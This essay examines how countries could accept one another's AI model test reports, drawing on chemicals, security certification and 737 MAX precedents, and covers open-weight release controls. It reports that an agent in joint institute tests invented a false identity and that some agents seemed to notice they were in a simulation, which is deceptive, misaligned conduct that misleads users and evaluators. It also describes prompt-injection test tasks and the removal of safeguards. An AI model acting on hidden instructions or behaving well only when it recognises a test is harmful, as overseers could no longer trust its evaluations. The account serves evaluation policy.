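About 1,000 new chemicals come onto the market every year, according to the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Companies often sell the same chemical in several of these countries, and each government wants to know whether it harms people or wildlife. *Mutual Acceptance of Data*, an OECD text, describes members' 1981 decision to avoid repeating safety tests. A member government must accept another country's safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines, which explain how to do each kind of test, and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice. These principles set standards for how a laboratory organises, performs and reports its studies.

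Suppose a Korean laboratory tests whether a new solvent kills fish, and the manufacturer then wants to sell the solvent in Germany. If the laboratory met both conditions, the German authorities have to accept its data. But they can still decide that the solvent is too dangerous to sell, even if the Korean authorities allowed it based on the same data.

The German authorities also have to trust the Korean officials who check the laboratory. A second OECD act, from 1989, set out how governments recognise one another's monitoring of laboratories. Evaluators visit each country's monitoring programme to see whether it works, according to *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*. Countries outside the OECD can join provisionally and become full participants once their monitoring programme passes an OECD evaluation. Seven have joined so far. PIC/S audits drug inspectorates in much the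 same way, but its members don't have to accept one another's inspections.

The OECD estimates that the system saves about €309 million a year and reduces animal testing. Although the OECD is assessing its own programme, the saving is plausible because a single long-term animal study can be very expensive.

The duty to accept data covers only tests done by agreed methods. Nanomaterials, which are made of extremely small particles, can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. In 2013, more than thirty years after the original decision, the OECD was still adapting its guidelines so that data on nanomaterials could qualify. AI institutes have far fewer settled methods, and new models appear every few months.

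The OECD can publish every detail of its chemical test methods because publication doesn't change a chemical's properties. If AI institutes published their questions, developers could train models on them, perhaps by accident, and the scores would become meaningless. The institutes would have to share the questions with one another and hide them from developers. Even this may not fully solve the problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of AI developers, testers and customers. When the tester kept its questions and scoring weights secret, scores became a better guide to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but a worse one on a few. The paper treats this as a hypothesis to investigate because the market was simulated.

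### Security certificates and the 2014 ceiling

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product, a national authority certifies the result, and the other countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept the certificate. Governments mostly use these certificates when deciding what to buy.

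Evaluations have seven levels. At higher levels the evaluators look more closely, but the product isn't necessarily more secure. At level 2 they rely mainly on a design outline and some testing, while at level 4 they also examine source code. Under the previous version of the arrangement, from May 2000, members recognised certificates up to level 4. GovLoop, a website for public servants, advised buyers who saw a higher level to ask whether the product was certified in their own country, because otherwise the certificate might not count for more than level 4.

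The members lowered this ceiling in 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, the current arrangement recognises ordinary certificates only up to level 2. It makes an exception for products evaluated strictly against a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of security requirements for one type of product, such as disk encryption. Government agencies, manufacturers and laboratories write these profiles together.

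The change goes back to a meeting in Paris in September 2012. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* records that every member supported the new profiles as a way to get "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". Two unnamed members objected to limiting everything else to level 2. Their objection is understandable, since a manufacturer that had paid for a level 4 evaluation in one country might now get credit for only level 2 in another.

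The lower limit probably exists because deeper evaluations depend more on judgement. Two laboratories can easily agree on whether a manual describes the product correctly, but they are less likely to agree when searching the design for weaknesses, because one may find a flaw the other misses. A common profile reduces this problem by specifying what both should look for.

The most important tests of frontier models, in which experts spend weeks trying to get a model to do something dangerous, are closer to the upper levels. AI institutes could likewise recognise results only from tests they had specified together, perhaps starting with a particular kind of hacking task. Countries without testers could still take part. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, Cyprus joined the arrangement in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant, which means that it accepts certificates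 but does not issue them.

### Joint tests by the AI institutes

The international network of AI institutes has been studying how much test results depend on the method used. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's third joint exercise, which involved eight countries and the European Commission. The United States did not take part, but the participants used the US centre's version of one hacking test. They were more interested in the methods than in the models' scores.

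Singapore led the first half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes tested two models as agents, which could use software tools to carry out tasks. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller and open-weight. Each received 156 tasks in English and the same tasks in Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked for something plainly criminal. In others, a harmless request led the model to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. Still others were easy to mishandle, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

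Model A behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of cases, depending on the language, and Model B in about 14% to 35%. Each model attempted each task only once per language, so chance may explain some of the variation. Mistakes in translating the simulated tools also caused some tasks to fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

The choice of grader made a large difference. People and two other AI models graded every answer. One AI grader disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. For example, they considered a request to move money out of stolen accounts harmless, and at least one passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question.

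The AI grader was much stricter than staff at Japan's institute on one set of 25 English tasks, which used hidden instructions to try to make the agent leak private data. Staff passed one model on 84% of these tasks, but the AI grader passed the same answers on only 28%. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 50%, the model would have passed under the staff's grading and failed under the AI grader's.

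People also disagreed, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The French institute's appendix lists Model A's English pass rate as 60%, but the main text gives the model's highest rate in any language as about 57%. The gap is about five tasks, which matters only if the model is close to the pass mark. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) have since run another joint test on data leaks, partly to look into these disagreements.

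Britain led the second half, on hacking. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two openly available models, E and F, on 40 professional-level puzzles called Cybench and 79 easier ones called Intercode. They agreed on a common set-up, with ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit on how much text the model could process, then changed one setting at a time.

The results varied less than expected. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the model's tools made no significant difference, and doubling the text limit hardly helped. Increasing the randomness of the answers lowered Model E's performance but not Model F's. The choice of puzzles mattered most, since both models did far worse on Cybench. This is encouraging, but both models failed most of the hard puzzles, and the settings that made no difference to them might matter more for a stronger model.

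The rule for counting successes could also change the result. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not on others. A tester who tried each puzzle once would record many of these as failures, while one who required only one success in ten attempts would count all 45 as solved. The second rule is probably the better guide to danger because a criminal can try again after failing.

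Rates of progress may be easier to agree on than a model's exact ability. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated these estimates under different assumptions about the human times. The rate at which models improve changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the estimate for each model could be 2.3 times too high or too low. This matters because a release decision usually depends on whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

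### What users could turn the model into

In the fraud tests, a model passed a malicious task only if it refused outright. But users can train refusals out of an open-weight model, so a very capable model that refuses every criminal request would score well and could still be dangerous once modified. A clumsy model that agrees to everything would score badly but might do little harm. The French institute suggested measuring the share of malicious tasks that a model completes in full, which is more useful for this purpose.

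Even this measures only what the model can do with today's tools. A year after release, somebody might connect it to better agent software, train it on new data or have a stronger model plan its work. In the hacking tests, Model F often stopped working on difficult puzzles long before it reached its text limit. A later user might find a way to keep it going, and nobody knows how many more puzzles it would then solve.

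Testers of an open-weight model have to modify it themselves and give it the best tools they can find. Their result depends on their skill and persistence, which makes a finding of safety hard for another country to rely on. Suppose British testers get a model to break into a simulated power company. Canadian testers can load the same weights, follow the same steps and confirm the result. But if the British team fails, the Canadians learn only that one team failed in the time it had. A release approval depends mostly on failures of this kind. A receiving regulator could reasonably act on a foreign finding of danger after a quick check, but it should trust a finding of safety only as far as the testers' effort justifies.

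Open-weight models are easier to check than hosted ones in one respect. A provider can alter a hosted model without changing its name, but two institutes can confirm that they hold identical copies of an open-weight model by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. The receiving regulator could then repeat a sample of the tests, much as the FAA and EASA audit each other's approvals, but it would have to do this before the release.

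### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR recently read another organisation's safety evidence and decided whether it agreed, much as a receiving regulator would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued among other things that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims nobody intended. METR gave its assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

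Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Anthropic had acknowledged that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believed.

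A foreign regulator that accepted only the words "low risk" would have missed this reasoning and not known that the conclusion might soon stop holding. For an open-weight model, better tools could undermine the conclusion even if nobody changed the weights. Some of Anthropic's evidence, such as its monitoring of how its own staff use its models, would not apply to an open-weight model, because the company could not monitor someone running a downloaded copy.

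The reviewers also worked from Anthropic's internal report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

METR had wider access for its next assessment, but could publish less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still give its overall conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. This is better than publishing nothing, but a government that can't see the best evidence has to trust METR almost completely.

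The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If two governments differed in the same way, they would agree about the danger but could disagree about whether their treaty required them to act.

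### What a portable report would contain

A country would need to know much more than the score to use another country's test report. The table lists the minimum information needed for an open-weight model.

| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model | A digital fingerprint of the weights, and the software the testers used with them |
| Tasks | What the model had to do, in which languages, and whether it might have seen the questions in training |
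| Settings | The tools, randomness, text limit and number of attempts, and the rule for counting a success |
| Grading | Who or what graded the answers, how often graders disagreed, and a sample of full transcripts |
| Modification | How the testers tried to remove safeguards and increase the model's abilities, and how much time, skill and computing power they used |
| Comparison | How models already available performed on the same tests |
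| Test awareness | Any signs that the model knew it was being tested |
| Independence | The testers' access and pay, any conflicts of interest, and whether the developer could edit or block the report |
| Missing evidence | What the testers had to leave out, and which conclusions depend on it |
| Reasoning | Why the testers reached their conclusion, and what would change their minds |

Some of these entries come from problems in the joint exercise, where several agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One invented a false identity for an application form and then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. Test results are misleading if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

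The entry on modification would be the hardest to share, because a full description of how to remove a model's safeguards would help criminals do it. The institutes could publish how much effort the testers made and what the modified model could do, but they would need a separate, confidential version of the report to explain the methods to other governments. Every government that received the confidential version would have to keep it secret, and some governments would refuse to share it with a rival.

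The report would also need a record of corrections. When Anthropic revised an earlier risk report, METR (2026) reviewed both versions and published an appendix on how its two reviews differed. Such a record would matter more under a recognition agreement, because another regulator might already have relied on the first version.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against moving too quickly to verification and audits. She points out that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check, and that no one has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A common report form would help with the first problem but not the second. Testers could complete the form after running a poor test, although the form would give a careful reader a better chance of noticing.

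### When a report should expire

A test report should lapse as soon as the developer changes the weights, even slightly, because a little extra training can greatly alter a model's behaviour. It should also lapse if the test questions have leaked, if the graders are found to have made serious mistakes, or if a new tool sharply improves the scores of similar models.

Otherwise, it should expire after a fixed period. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on AI risk even over a few months, so a year would be too long. Three months might be a reasonable maximum between the end of testing and the release. If the developer missed that deadline, the testers could use the latest tools to repeat the parts most likely to have changed. By contrast, when Common Criteria members lowered their ceiling in 2014, they continued to recognise certificates issued under the previous rules. If an AI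 agreement did the same, a developer could publish a model based on tests that the agreement's members no longer trusted.

The expiry of a safety report can stop other governments from citing it as evidence that the model is safe, even though weights that are already public can't be recalled. It can also prompt someone to retest the model, so that hospitals and banks know what attackers might be able to do with it. Findings of danger should last longer because a downloaded copy keeps its abilities, though a model's ability to exploit a particular software flaw matters less once most users have fixed the flaw.

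## Why can a country stop a foreign drug or aircraft but not a downloaded model?

A country can keep a foreign drug off its market or stop a foreign aircraft from flying in its airspace, but it can't block an open-weight model in the same way. Once a developer in one country has published the weights, people everywhere can download them, even where the regulator refused the model or never reviewed it. Governments can still make a large model harder to run or to use in business, but these controls work mainly on people who obey the law.

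### Tablets, an aircraft and a file

The importer of the blood-pressure tablets from New Jersey needs a licence to bring them into Germany, as well as a marketing approval for the drug and a Qualified Person's certificate for each batch. Customs officers can hold a shipment that lacks its papers. If a fault appears later, the authorities can order a recall, and the importer uses the batch number and its sales records to find the wholesalers and pharmacies that have the tablets. The recall protects only patients who have not yet taken any.

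Aircraft are even easier to find. A German buyer can't fly the business jet from Kansas until Germany has registered it and issued a certificate of airworthiness. If the jet belongs to a foreign company and only visits, Germany can inspect it on the ground or close its airspace to it. Regulators can also ground a whole type. When they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, airlines had only a few hundred, each on some country's register, and could hardly have flown one in secret.

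Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model from July 2026, has weights that take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the trade news site Forkast. They fit on an external hard drive, and an office with a one-gigabit connection could download them in just over three hours. The download requires no import licence and does not pass through customs. Moonshot cannot know who has a copy, because anyone who downloads the file can pass it on, and the licence permits this. Users can also modify the weights, which changes the file's digital fingerprint, so a search for the original would miss the altered copies.

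If a government with authority over Moonshot ordered a recall, the company could delete the model from its own page, but everyone who had already downloaded it would still have a working copy.

### What a refusal achieves

Suppose Canada and Japan both belong to a scheme for approving AI models, and a Canadian developer applies in both countries. Canada approves the model, but Japan refuses it because it is too good at hacking. If the product were a drug, Japan's refusal would protect Japanese patients. But if the model is open-weight, the developer can publish the weights in Canada and anyone in Japan can download them the same day. The Japanese government could forbid companies to use the model, but it couldn't prevent people from having it.

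Even if Japan could block every download of a model approved in Canada, it would still be exposed. A drug mainly harms the people who take it, so keeping it out of a country protects the people there. But a hacker in a third country could use the model to attack a Japanese hospital. Japan's safety would depend on Canada's decision, which Japanese regulators had no part in.

Once one country approves the release of an open-weight model, people in other countries can therefore download it, whether or not their governments recognise the approval. Recognition would still matter to businesses, since it could determine where they may legally sell services built on the model, but withholding it would not stop anyone who wants to misuse the weights.

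A release from outside the scheme has the same effect, except that no member has approved it. It also weakens the members' later decisions. If a foreign developer has already published a model that is good at hacking, a Canadian developer can argue that its own equally capable model adds almost no danger. The argument would often be correct about marginal risk, and the members would gradually come to accept a level of risk set by an outsider.

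### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot opened K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and said the weights would follow by 27 July. Within a day, K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Because the hosted version came first, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had a chance to examine the model before anyone could download it. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

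In one test, K3 had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5, but K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result suggests that K3 could break into small, badly protected systems if someone gave it initial access.

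The other test used 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most serious thing an attacker can do with such a flaw is run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never managed this, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. However, the UK AISI and CAISI testers found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of these attacks.

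The results came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. By then the two institutes had learned much of what a receiving regulator would want to know, but neither had authority over a Chinese company or could withhold a certificate, as EASA can.

It is less clear that they should have wanted to stop the release, because four closed models already available to the public had completed the same network attack, two of them in most of their attempts. But the providers of those models can watch for hackers and close their accounts, while nobody can monitor or cut off a person running K3 at home.

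### How far open models trail closed ones

In July, Britain's AISI estimated the gap between open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave both kinds of model 70 hacking tasks, from exercises for beginners to problems for people with ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. It then matched each open model to an earlier closed model with similar results. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it only matched a model almost seven months older.

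This is where the estimate of four to seven months comes from. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. It thinks its tests slightly underrate the open models, because the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from them, and it warns against applying the figure to other dangers, such as biological ones. The research group Epoch AI reached a similar result with its own index of hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, a later model from the same laboratory, six to seven months behind.

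In its newest comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AISI found that K3's Chinese successor, K3.1 Pro, did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro about five months later, in November. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the hacking ability available to everyone has risen.

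AISI describes the gap as time to prepare. Companies that defend networks can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally good model without safeguards. Regulators can also use the gap as a forecast. When they restrict a hosted model because it is too dangerous, they should expect a similar model to be available for download in about half a year, unless that model's developer or the developer's government decides against releasing it.

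Developers sometimes reduce a model's dangerous abilities before release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attack code and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. No foreign government could have required this. It is uncertain how much the reduction helped, since the model still matched Mythos 5 in the British tests and users may be able to train the skill back into it.

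### The June 2026 export directive

The case of Mythos 5 had already shown that a government can do much more about a hosted model than a downloaded one. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

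This was close to a perfect recall, because one directive to one company removed two products from every country and no user could keep a copy. It was also very crude. American customers lost the models even though the directive did not apply to them, and allied governments lost them without having a say. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that the department was worried about the models' hacking abilities and had lifted the controls by early July.

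If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos 5, the same directive could have stopped the company from distributing more copies but would not have affected the existing ones. By November this problem was real, because anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which had similar hacking ability, and the department had no company to send a directive to.

Competitors used the episode to advertise open weights. The day after the directive, GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, released the model and promised "borderless access". A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on one from Alibaba, and a Japanese laboratory promoted a new model as free from the risk of export controls. Lawfare calls all three announcements responses to American policy. That is probably true of the advertising, but the models must have been nearly ready before the directive. Customers had reason to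 worry, because a hospital that depends on a hosted model can lose it without warning because of a decision in Washington. A hospital can keep a model it has downloaded, which is one of the main reasons to want open weights and also what makes their release so hard to regulate.

### Control at the point of departure

Drug and aviation regulators can stop a foreign product when it enters their country. Only the government with authority over the developer can reliably stop an open-weight model, and it must do so before the weights are published. At present, this is usually the Chinese government.

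In July, China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS. Nine days after that news broke, President Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai urging his audience to encourage open source and calling for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a compromise in which developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. This resembles the proposal by Özcan and colleagues that a developer's freedom to publish a model should depend on how safe the model proves in testing.

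On 16 October China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model that stays on its provider's computers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American directive in June, by contrast, treated access to a hosted model as an export. The Chinese approach makes more sense as a safety measure, because a provider can cut off a foreign user later but cannot take back a model file once it is abroad.

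China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, emphasises that companies could still export technologies that are restricted rather than banned if they followed the rules. Vivek Chilukuri's October paper for CNAS, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, interprets the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights.

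If China adopts these controls, its officials will in effect decide which Chinese models the rest of the world can download. That might prevent some dangerous releases, but the officials would be reviewing what China could lose, so a model could pass and still endanger hospitals in Brazil. Foreign governments would have no right to see the evidence. The controls also wouldn't affect K3 or any other model that is already out.

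The United States, by contrast, has no legal tools for regulating published weights, according to Cheung and Wang, and the August testing framework exempts open-weight models. The Commerce Department's January 2025 export rules for model weights, which it soon dropped, excluded published weights because the department judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks.

### The controls that remain after release

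After publication, a government can still put pressure on the businesses that help people find, run or pay for a model.

| Point of control | Whom it stops | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download sites | People who look only on the main sites | Anyone who has a copy or can find one elsewhere |
| Cloud services | People without their own hardware who rent from a cooperating provider | Owners of suitable computers, and customers of foreign providers |
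| Public procurement | Government agencies and their suppliers | Everyone else |
| Business use | Companies with a reputation to protect and fines to fear | Criminals, foreigners, and employees who don't tell their employer |
| Advanced chips | Developers planning large training runs, and firms that want to serve many users | People who already have chips, smuggle them or rent them abroad |

Removing a model from download sites is most useful in the first hours, before many people have copied it. After that, it is mainly an inconvenience. *Model Panic*, published by R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, asks whether blocking one provider controls a capability at all, or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. Removing a model from download sites usually affects only how easily people can get it.

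Cloud services are a better place to intervene. A cloud company can see which customers rent enough computers to run a very large model. If it also runs the model for them, it can watch for abuse and close accounts, as the provider of a hosted model does. This restores some supervision over customers who rent, but a government can require it only of providers within its jurisdiction.

The United States has relied more on procurement. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the country had neither banned these models outright nor put their developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. It was combining purchasing bans with support for American open models, while American companies made it harder to train a rival on their models' outputs.

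A wider ban on business use would be difficult to enforce. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. A company may not even know that a supplier's software contains one. The committee compares the situation with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to spend billions of dollars on removing it. Removal was at least possible, because carriers could physically take the equipment off their masts.

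A ban on use still protects the user from the model, much as a drug ban protects the patient. The American testing centre has found significant security weaknesses in Chinese open-weight models, according to CNAS (2026), and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the ways these models behave differently. A firm that avoids such a model avoids these problems, but it gets no protection from a hacker who attacks it with the same model. Anthropic makes a similar point about military dangers. It considers use by American businesses irrelevant to those dangers and suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army.

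Chip controls work earlier, by limiting who can train the next model. But CNAS reports that Chinese developers get around them by smuggling American-designed chips, using data centres abroad and training on the outputs of American models. The controls may also encourage the releases that worry regulators, because a laboratory with few chips struggles to serve its users while it trains its next model. Tech Policy Press gives this as a reason Chinese start-ups publish their weights, which lets others run the models on their own computers.

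### Does costly hardware buy time?

Supporters of these controls can argue that a very large model is useless to most people who download it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights alone would fill the memory of about ten of Nvidia's H200 chips, and a machine of that size costs several hundred thousand dollars. Lawfare compares open weights with the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once supplied to poorer countries, and says the weights are useless without the technology around them. On this view, a government that can't control the file can still control most practical use of the model by controlling chips and cloud services.

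The need for expensive hardware may stop a teenager with a laptop from running a large model, but it is a weaker barrier to anyone willing to rent by the hour. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt at attacking its simulated company network would cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's less capable V4-Pro. An attacker therefore doesn't need to buy the hardware if even one provider will run the model without asking what it is for. A criminal group that had made a few million dollars from ransoms could also buy the machine itself.

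A country also can't rely on hardware requirements to keep out smaller models. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models already run on personal devices. These are well behind the frontier, but they are improving, and cloud controls don't affect them. Any delay from hardware requirements is therefore temporary, and it is longest for the largest models.

Critics also argue that restrictions push people to use models where nobody monitors them. If American clouds had to refuse K3, a law-abiding start-up might switch to an American model, but others would run K3 on their own machines or rent from a foreign company that doesn't monitor for abuse. Just Security accepts that export controls may cause delay but doubts that they can succeed once open releases have spread innovation around the world. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American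 rules penalising open weights would give other countries the lead in open models, and that American regulators would find it harder to influence those countries' developers.

The strength of this argument depends on how much supervision a restriction would remove. Most businesses that run a downloaded model on their own computers have no outside supervision, and the House committee could not track much of their use even without a ban. A good cloud provider, however, does watch its customers. A sensible policy would let such providers offer K3 if they monitor for abuse and check who is renting very large amounts of computing power. Most ordinary users would then stay on services where someone can see misuse, and a determined attacker would at least have to find another supplier.

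A few months' delay helps if people use it to strengthen defences. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, though hospitals and small businesses are often slow to install the fixes. Biological defences take much longer to build. For biological threats, the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* recommends focusing on the other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory access, materials, equipment and made-to-order DNA. It may understate how much a capable model can make up for a lack of expertise, but a country can control access to these things at its own border and through its own suppliers. A company that screens DNA orders can refuse a dangerous sequence without knowing which model the customer used or which government approved it.

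## What happens when one regulator is weak or lenient?

When regulators accept one another's approvals, one regulator's mistake can affect every country in the scheme. A regulator may approve a bad product because its staff lack skill, because it depends on the industry for fees or jobs, because it leaves too many checks to the manufacturer, or because politicians have exempted the product. This can happen in rich countries as well as poor ones. The American FAA, which other regulators trusted most, was responsible for aviation's worst recent failure of this kind.

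### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an airliner from 1967. The FAA's Changed Product Rule required Boeing to show that the changed parts, and any parts they affected, met the requirements, but it did not require the FAA to reassess the rest of the aircraft. One change was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on a single sensor to detect when the nose was pointing up too steeply and then pushed it down. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly force the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

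American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check a design on the agency's behalf. By 2016 the agency had delegated 87% of the certification work to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

After two of the aircraft crashed, the FAA invited NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU, to review how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for it independently, and that some of the engineers overseeing Boeing had limited experience of key parts of the aircraft. MCAS began as a fairly mild system and became much more aggressive during development, but the certification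 documents were not kept up to date. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA staff who set training requirements did not fully know what the system did. The review did not object to delegation itself, which is common around the world, but the reviewers heard of undue pressure on Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed regulatory capture, among other things, and argued that the regulatory system is at fault if an aircraft can comply with the rules and still crash twice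 in five months. This matters for mutual recognition because a foreign auditor who had checked whether the FAA was following its procedures would have found that it was.

### What Europe and Canada accepted

EASA approved the MAX in the same month as the FAA. Its engineers concentrated on the new features the Americans had pointed out, such as the engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to them as new or critical. The US-EU procedures let EASA review whatever was unusual, but EASA relied on Boeing and the FAA to tell it what was unusual. An engineer from Pratt & Whitney Canada later told Canadian MPs that without such help, a second authority is looking for "a needle in a haystack".

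Canada examined the aircraft more closely in some respects. In November 2016 its test pilots found that the automatic flight control system could unexpectedly raise the nose and start a climb during a rapid descent. They also disagreed with how Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's behaviour in a stall. Transport Canada sent the FAA a formal "concern paper" on each problem. It approved the aircraft in June 2017 with both papers still open, as the House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities reported in *A Study of Aircraft Certification in Canada in Light of Two Incidents* (2021). According to the papers, Transport Canada did this because it did not want to delay the deliveries Boeing had promised to Canadian airlines.

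Officials told the committee that delivery dates help them set priorities but do not determine the outcome. Answers to the two papers might not have exposed the danger of MCAS. But Canada had a right to a second review and postponed part of it to suit a manufacturer's schedule, which makes the review look less independent than it formally was.

An AI institute that accepts a partner's tests could easily make EASA's mistake. If a developer describes its new model as a modest update and the partner believes it, the institute may spend all its time on the features in the developer's summary. The institute should choose at least some of its own tests before reading that summary.

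### The order of the groundings

The first MAX crash, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to tell pilots how to respond, and EASA adopted the order the same day. Less than two weeks later, the United States and Canada signed a plan to work towards accepting each other's certificates with little or no further technical review.

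On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Indonesia followed within hours. The FAA announced that day that the MAX was still airworthy. On 12 March EASA, Britain, Australia, India and Singapore all suspended flights, while Canada's transport minister said he would still board one. Canada closed its airspace to the MAX on 13 March, and the FAA grounded it later that day. By 18 March all 387 aircraft were on the ground.

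The FAA, which had certified the 737 MAX, was among the last large regulators to ground it. Other countries had accepted the FAA's certificate but kept the power to stop flights, and they used it before the FAA acknowledged a problem. If the scheme had required them to wait for the FAA, the MAX would have flown for about another day in much of the world, and perhaps far longer, since the foreign groundings put pressure on the FAA.

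### How the second reviews changed

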